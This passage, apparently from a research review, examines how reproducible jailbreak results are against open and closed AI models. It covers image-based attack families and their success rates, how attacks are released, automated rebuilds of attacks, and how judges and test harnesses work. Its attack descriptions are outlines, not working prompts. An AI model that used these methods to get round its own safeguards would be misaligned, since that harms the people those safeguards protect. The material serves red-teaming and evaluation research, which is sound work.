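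Chao and colleagues shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publishing them. One of their arguments for release is that developers can make models safer by training them on the prompts. But if developers do this, the prompts stop working, and a later team can no longer confirm the published success rate.

The benchmark's documentation warns against judging a model's robustness with the stored prompts alone. The prompts are better suited to checking an old claim. The saved responses may stay useful for this longer than the prompts, because anyone can read the responses and decide whether the judge was right, even after the model has changed.

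### PHANTOM's image attacks on open and closed models

PHANTOM applies the same idea to pictures. Gallivanone and colleagues released 47,524 attacks, each pairing a picture with a text prompt, based on 7,826 forbidden requests in ten categories. They made them against six open-weight models, using five published attack families. BAP and IDEATOR pair a picture with a rewritten prompt, while MML, FC Attack and CSDJ put harmful text inside the picture.

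The team drew 1,100 attacks from each family, 20 for each of 55 subcategories, and sent them to nine open-weight and six closed models. An automatic classifier judged the responses, and nobody checked them by hand. The table gives success rates for the closed models and for Qwen3.6-27B, one of the open-weight models. The last row is a simple average of the five rates above it.

| Attack family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B |
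|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 16% | 49% | 8% | 44% | 39% | 38% | 40% |
| IDEATOR | 30% | 38% | 9% | 33% | 26% | 53% | 19% |
| MML | 76% | 85% | 56% | 3% | 15% | 43% | 86% |
| FC Attack | 61% | 71% | 71% | 63% | 67% | 37% | 77% |
| CSDJ | 79% | 83% | 78% | 75% | 78% | 66% | 69% |
| Average | 52% | 65% | 44% | 43% | 45% | 48% | 58% |

The three Claude versions have almost the same average, but individual attacks gave very different results. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, BAP's success rate rose from 8% to 44%, while MML's fell from 56% to 3%. A team that re-tested only one of these attacks would conclude either that Opus had become much easier to attack or that Anthropic had fixed image jailbreaks, depending on which attack it chose. Because the files are public, a later team can repeat both tests.

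Closed models sometimes returned empty responses, probably because of a filter. Gallivanone and colleagues got far more empty responses from the Claude models than from the GPT models, and counted them as failed attacks. Because the success rates don't separate empty responses from written refusals, they can't show whether the model or a filter caused the differences in success.

The paper says the team selected the 1,100 attacks per family once and reused them for every model, but the MML results don't fit this. The privacy category has five subcategories, so it should have 100 attacks and its success rates should be whole percentages. The MML rates for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are whole percentages, but 61.32% for Opus 4.6 and 73.45% for GPT-5.4 are impossible with 100 attacks. The fall from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was therefore measured on two different sets of MML attacks. It is probably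 still real, because the set sent to Opus 4.7 appears to be the one that succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5.5.

Gemini's MML results look stranger, with success rates of 1% to 4% in the first four categories and more than 90% in the eighth and ninth. GPT-5.4, apparently tested on the same attacks, had rates of 68% to 74% in the first four. The CSDJ attack succeeded on Gemini 39% to 86% of the time in those same four categories, so stricter filters on those topics may not explain the low MML rates. Failed API calls could also explain them, since an empty reply caused by an error would count as a refusal. Saved responses with dates would show which explanation is right.

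The paper gives no access dates for the closed models, so readers can't be certain whether the GPT-5.4 tests came before or after OpenAI repaired that model's image encoder. It also gives the number of attack families as four in one place and three in another, while its tables list five, probably because the collection grew while the team was writing. A team reproducing the results should record which release of the files it downloaded and find out which 1,100 attacks the original tests used.

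### Publishing, sharing on request and waiting

Chao and colleagues also defend publishing attack prompts on the grounds that the code for most attacks is already public and most of the forbidden information is available through search engines. The argument about code is weaker for image attacks. Gallivanone and colleagues released PHANTOM because making such attacks is too expensive for many research groups, but the release also removes this cost for people with bad intentions. They call the collection dual-use and added content warnings and category labels, which help honest users but don't prevent misuse.

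Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab spent about 15 hours testing gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found a text jailbreak that succeeded about 85% of the time when they allowed several rewordings of each request. They described the general idea but withheld the exact prompts, the code and hundreds of pages of harmful responses. They may share the code or data with "a reputable researcher".

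The team says it withheld the prompts because the attack is highly successful, but also that stronger attacks are already public and that its description wouldn't help even a skilled attacker. It also cites caution and "optics". The team withheld the responses too. It thinks its automatic judge missed some successes and says a stricter definition of success would give a much lower rate, but outsiders can't check either point without the responses.

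The case for withholding the prompts is stronger because the model is open-weight. OpenAI can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a published attack would keep working on them, and a researcher who obtained the prompts could check the result at any time. With a closed model, a patch can end both the danger and the chance to reproduce the result.

| Policy | What a third party can verify | What remains uncertain | Example |
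|---|---|---|---|
| Public release with the paper | Anyone can resend the files and, if the responses are included, score them again | Why the files fail later, once the provider has had them | JailbreakBench, PHANTOM |
| Access on request | Approved researchers can make the same checks | Whether the team will approve a critic, and whether it will still answer requests in later years | Roe and colleagues |
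| Release after a delay | Anyone can make the same checks, but only after the delay | Whether a closed model has changed or been retired by then | HarmBench, an earlier benchmark |
| Description only | Others can try to rebuild the attack and run it | Whether a failure comes from the rebuilt files | Qian and Li |

Sharing attack inputs only on request limits misuse and leaves the provider with less to train on. But the original team decides who may check its work, and other readers may never learn the results of a private check. An independent body that held the files and handled the requests would reduce this problem.

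Delaying the release of attack files gives the provider time to respond before the attack becomes public, and the delay can be short. HarmBench's team released its attack strings on February 26, 2024, in the same month as its paper, but the first version of the JailbreakBench paper still said that HarmBench had released none. Long delays are riskier for closed models, because files released a year after the test may arrive when the model is already retired or close to it.

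A team that delays release can still publish a checksum for each file immediately. A checksum is a short code calculated from all the file's contents, so even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. When the team releases the files, anyone can recompute the checksums to confirm that the files haven't changed since publication. Until then, the checksums reveal almost nothing about the attack.

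A team could publish a random half of its attack files and keep the rest private. Suppose that 47 of 100 files work and the team releases 50 of the 100. If a later test finds two or three successes among the released files and more than 20 among the private ones, the provider has probably blocked the published files without fixing the weakness. If neither half works, the fix is broader, or something else about the test has changed.

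Keeping half of the prompts private only works if the provider doesn't have them either, which conflicts with the usual practice of giving the provider everything before publication. The provider may also have logged the prompts during the original test. As a compromise, the team could describe the weakness in full to the provider and hand over the remaining prompts after a re-test on a fixed date.

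## Re-implemented attacks and shared test harnesses

If a paper comes without working code, a later team has to rebuild the attack, and a low success rate may then mean only that the rebuild was faulty. *Jailbreak Foundry* used AI models to write the code for 30 attacks and measured how far the rebuilds' success rates differed from the published ones, which helps in interpreting a low rate. It also provides a harness, shared software that runs attacks, targets and judges under the same settings and logs the results.

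### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds an attack

Three AI models work in turn:

1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and any official code. It writes a plan that lists the attack's steps, prompts and default settings.
2. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the plan into a module for the harness and fixes it until it runs without errors on at least one request.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the plan, without running it, and sends back a list of faults. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor finds no deviation or they reach a limit on rounds.

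The system then runs the module under the original paper's settings, with the same question set, a target model of the same name and, where feasible, the same judge. If the success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and can try once to fix the code. A rebuild takes 28 minutes on average.

The main weak point is the planner. The coder and auditor are told not to read the paper, so if the planner misreads it, the auditor can approve code that repeats the mistake. The team tested this by replacing one model at a time with Kimi K2.5. With Kimi as the planner, the success rate of one complicated attack, GTA, fell from 100% to 46%. With Kimi as the coder or the auditor, it was 98%. A human team that misread the same paper could see as large a drop, and on a closed model it would look as if the vendor had patched the attack.

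### Thirty attacks and a mean gap near zero

On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This mean is close to zero because large gaps in both directions cancel out. The table shows some of these gaps.

| Attack | Target | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
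| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| TrojFill | GPT-4o | 97.0% | 87.5% | −9.5 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The paper prints TrojFill's gap as −6.3, but its own columns give −9.5. Two other gaps are also misprinted. The mean signed gap of +0.26 comes from the correct gaps, but the paper's mean absolute gap of 5.7 points comes from the misprinted ones and should be 5.9. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of their published rates, six missed by 5 to 10 points, and six missed by more than 10.

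The repair step also pushes the mean up. It runs only when a rebuild scores far too low, and the system keeps the repaired version only if it scores at least as high as before. The six attacks that went through it were 16.2 points too low on average before repair. Without this step, the overall mean would have been between about −1.5 and −1.8.

Some of the spread may be due to chance. Seventeen of the 30 rebuilt rates are even whole percentages, as they would be if each test used 50 questions. If an attack's true success rate is 85%, two independent tests of 50 questions differ by 5.7 points on average. The larger gaps need another explanation. The team attributes SATA-MLM's extra 20 points partly to stronger retries in the rebuild than in the original attack.

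For five attacks, the team built one version from the paper alone and another with the official code as well. Using the code raised the average success rate by about 20 percentage points, and GTA's by 49. The code mostly supplied details such as defaults, retries and prompt formatting. A team that rebuilds an attack from a description could therefore see half of the effect disappear even if the model hasn't changed.

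The original helper model for one attack, ABJ, came from an unavailable provider, so the rebuild used GPT-4o mini. The rebuild's success rate was 4.9 points above the published one. Changing the helper model had lowered the success rate of Takemoto's rewording attack by about 16 points, so such a substitution can move a result in either direction.

All 30 comparisons used closed targets: GPT-4o for 19 attacks, GPT-4 for nine, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one each. The team gives no version dates for these models, so the GPT-4 it tested may be a different version from the one in the original papers. At least some of the tests took place after December 2025, when one of the attacks first appeared. Few of these comparisons will be repeatable for long, because OpenAI is about to shut down the June 2023 GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-4o versions.

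None of the 30 attacks uses pictures or sound, and *Jailbreak Foundry*'s conference slides list multimodal attacks as future work. The results show that text attacks on closed models often reproduce when a team re-runs the method with the same question set and judge. Image and voice attacks may reproduce less often, since they also depend on how the service processes the input.

### A failed reproduction on the same model version

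*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) describes a failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak on the same version of the model. The attack, from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), translates a forbidden request into a language with little training data, such as Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. The original paper reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and printed the start of one answer, to a request about explosives.

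Souly and colleagues sent the same request to the same dated version at temperature zero and printed three complete answers. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information. The March 2023 version gave similar results. An update is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the model still answered in nearly the same way. The original team had measured the share of responses in which the model did not refuse, while Souly and colleagues looked for useful content.

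This check covered one request in one language, so it doesn't show what the 43% should have been. The three answers would probably still count as successes by the original standard. The attack again avoided a refusal, but the claim that it produces dangerous instructions did not reproduce.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to forbidden requests, which they sent to Dolphin, an open-weight model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions, which they sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that best prevented refusals tended to produce the worst answers. This helps explain why a phrase-matching judge overrated jailbreaks by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses.

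The team's own judge, StrongREJECT, gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages its ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is. It overrated jailbreaks by only 0.01. The team also trained a small open-weight judge, partly because a provider can change a hosted one and make results impossible to reproduce. Both versions are for text, and the team doesn't claim they work for images.

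### Harnesses for images and audio

A harness can hold the judge, the questions and the attack code constant across many models. MMJ-Bench, an early harness for image attacks, had six attacks, four defenses and six target models, according to *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). OmniSafeBench-MM itself has 13 attacks and 15 defenses. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 text and image attacks in one program. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the inputs. Its 16,320 cases combine 272 harmful requests with six styles of wording, five kinds of accompanying picture and two ways of giving the instruction (typed or inside a picture).

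| Harness | Inputs | What it holds constant | Some closed targets | Version information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafeBench-MM | Images | Questions, attack code, scoring rule | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | Dated names for Claude and ByteDance's Doubao, but not for GPT-5 or Gemini |
| OpenRT | Text and images | Attack code, settings and the interface to each model | GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Names without dates |
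| MMJailBench | Images | 16,320 fixed cases and the scoring rule | GPT-5 and models from the Gemini and Claude families | GPT-5 named without a date |
| AHELM | Audio | Prompts, one try, temperature zero | GPT-4o Audio, Gemini | Dated or numbered versions, plus a range of test dates |

Audio has fewer shared harnesses. *OpenRT* compares ten frameworks; eight handle only text, and none handles audio. *AHELM*, the only audio harness in the table, measures general ability and includes just one set of jailbreak prompts. *JALMBench*, by Peng et al., covers only jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues ran attacks and defenses on ten open-source models with a shared dataset and set of measures to make the results comparable.

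Results from two harnesses are still hard to compare because each defines success differently. Jia and colleagues require a response to score at least 3 out of 10 for harm, 3 out of 5 for answering the request and 3 out of 5 for detail. MMJailBench requires at least 4 on a five-point harm scale, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 was also the most resistant of the 16 models tested, with an attack success rate of 2.17%, against 78.38% for the weakest, GLM-4.6V. This doesn't prove that the judge is biased, but the team's open-weight judge would be safer for later comparisons because nobody can change it.

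*MMJailBench* also offers a way to tell a misread picture from a refusal. Besides the usual success rate, the team calculates

conditional ASR = successes / (all responses − responses that misunderstood the input).

Suppose a model misreads 40 of 100 pictures and gives 12 harmful answers. The attack's ordinary success rate is 12%, and its conditional rate, which counts only the 60 pictures the model read correctly, is 20%. If the provider then shrinks pictures more and the model misreads 70, it might give only six harmful answers. The ordinary rate would halve to 6% but the conditional rate would still be 20%, which would suggest that the drop came from the image processing and not from the model refusing more often.

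### FigStep in a newer harness

Jia and colleagues re-ran FigStep and report a 9.67% success rate on GPT-4o, compared with the 48% that Gong and colleagues reported. In the new harness, FigStep's rate on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that nobody had patched, also fell to about a fifth of the original, from 84% to 15.47%. The lower rate on GPT-4o is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI had fixed most of the problem.

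The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and may have used different sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Still, the new scoring rule and test conditions are enough to explain the fall on GPT-4o, so these figures give no reason to think OpenAI changed anything.

Tests with the same harness show that adding a filter can look like a patch to the model itself. The team put QGuard, a filter that checks requests, in front of GPT-4o. The success rate of MML, an attack that disguises harmful text in a picture, fell from 56.60% to 0.13%. The rate for CS-DJ, which scatters the model's attention across several images, fell only from 23.00% to 18.67%. A later tester who tried only MML would have concluded that the model had become safe, although its weights were the same and CS-DJ still worked nearly as often as before.

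When the target is a closed model, a test harness can record the model name that the service returns, the time of each request and every response. Without these records, a later team can reuse the same harness and still not know whether it tested the same system, because the provider may have changed its filters, image processing or system prompt. No harness can prevent such changes, keep a retired model running or restore a temperature setting that the provider has removed.

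### Open-weight models or deployed systems

These limits raise the question of whether jailbreak research should use closed models at all. Open-weight models provide better evidence about why an attack works because researchers can change one part at a time, such as the filter or the system prompt, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT. Anyone can also run the same attack on the same weights years later. Some teams already test only open models.

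Open models can be poor substitutes for closed ones. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s common test of ten models, attacks that package a request as code or another structured format succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also made by OpenAI. One attack worked on 94% of requests on GPT-5.1 and never on gpt-oss-120b. A researcher who tested only gpt-oss-120b would have missed one of GPT-5.1's main weaknesses.

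Souly and colleagues argued in 2024 that closed models also matter more for actual misuse. They reasoned that open models without safety training were already freely available but less capable than the leading closed ones, so most of the danger from jailbreak prompts came from deployed closed systems. This argument weakens as open models catch up. Even if they do, outsiders have a reason to keep testing deployed assistants, because otherwise the public would have only the providers' own reports about the systems most people use.

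If the team saved the responses, a test that nobody can repeat can still be good evidence of what a system did on a particular day, but it is much weaker evidence of what the system does now or why the attack worked. Teams should therefore test both deployed systems and open-weight models, and state which test supports each claim. For example, they need to test the deployed system to show that users could get a certain answer from the assistant in October, but they need open weights to show that pictures weaken refusals because of how models read them.

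### A complete test record

The record below is for an invented image attack on an invented closed model, with invented results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | vista-2-2026-08-03; the API returned this name with every response |
| Dates | October 12–14, 2026, with a time for each request |
| Route | The provider's own API, default image detail, no system prompt, fallback to other models off |
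| Attack files | 100 PNG pictures, one per forbidden request, each 700 × 700 pixels, with a SHA-256 checksum for each file |
| Attempts | 10 per picture; the team saved all 1,000 responses |
| Judge | An open-weight classifier run locally, with published instructions and a checksum of its weights; two people checked 100 of its verdicts |
| Result | 240 of 1,000 attempts worked (24%); 47 of 100 requests worked at least once |
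| Blocked requests | The API labeled 180 of the 1,000 attempts as blocked by a filter |
| Requests without the attack | The same 100 requests, typed, 10 attempts each: 6% worked |
| Open-weight control | A downloaded model, with the same pictures, attempts and judge: 61% worked |
| Harmless comparison inputs | 20 ordinary pictures and 20 typed questions, 10 answers each, on the same days |
| 95% interval | 18% to 30% for similar requests; 22% to 26% for these 100 requests |

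The record has two intervals because it can answer two questions. If the success rates of individual requests have a standard deviation of 32 points, the interval for similar requests in general is

24 ± 1.96 × 32 / √100,

or about 18% to 30%. A re-test that sends the same 100 pictures has less uncertainty, because only the randomness between attempts matters. That gives the narrower interval of 22% to 26%. On an unchanged system, two such tests would differ by less than 3 points about 95% of the time. (Both calculations treat the ten attempts on a picture as independent.)

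### Re-testing six months later

In April 2027, a second team verifies the checksums, sends the same pictures ten times each and uses the same judge. If it finds 23%, it has reproduced the result. If it finds 5%, the drop is far too large to be chance, and the rest of the record helps explain it.

| What else the second team finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The control's success rate also fell, from 61% to 30% | Its own set-up differs from the first team's; it can't yet say anything about the provider |
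| The control and harmless answers are unchanged, and labeled blocks rose from 18% to 75% | A stricter filter very probably caused most of the fall |
| The control is unchanged, and answers to harmless pictures changed but answers to typed questions did not | The provider probably changed its image processing, which may have spoiled the attack pictures |
| The control is unchanged, and both kinds of harmless answers changed | The model, system prompt or hardware changed, but this may not be why the attack fails |
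| The control is unchanged, and new pictures made with the same method work 23% of the time | The old pictures stopped working, but the weakness remains |
| The provider retired the dated model, and its successor scores 5% | The successor resists these pictures; nobody can now repeat the original test, but anyone can rescore the saved responses |

The control distinguishes the first row from the others. The control model's weights are fixed, so its success rate should stay within about 4 points of 61%. If it doesn't, the second team should look for a fault in its software, judge or image handling before reporting a patch.

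Leaving out even one field can mislead the second team. If the first paper had reported the 47% without the number of attempts, a re-test with one attempt per picture would find about 24% on an unchanged system, and the rate would appear to have halved.

The record requires 2,400 requests to the closed model, 2,000 of them forbidden. Most research groups can afford this, but a provider may suspend an account that sends so many. Both teams should ask the provider for permission first.
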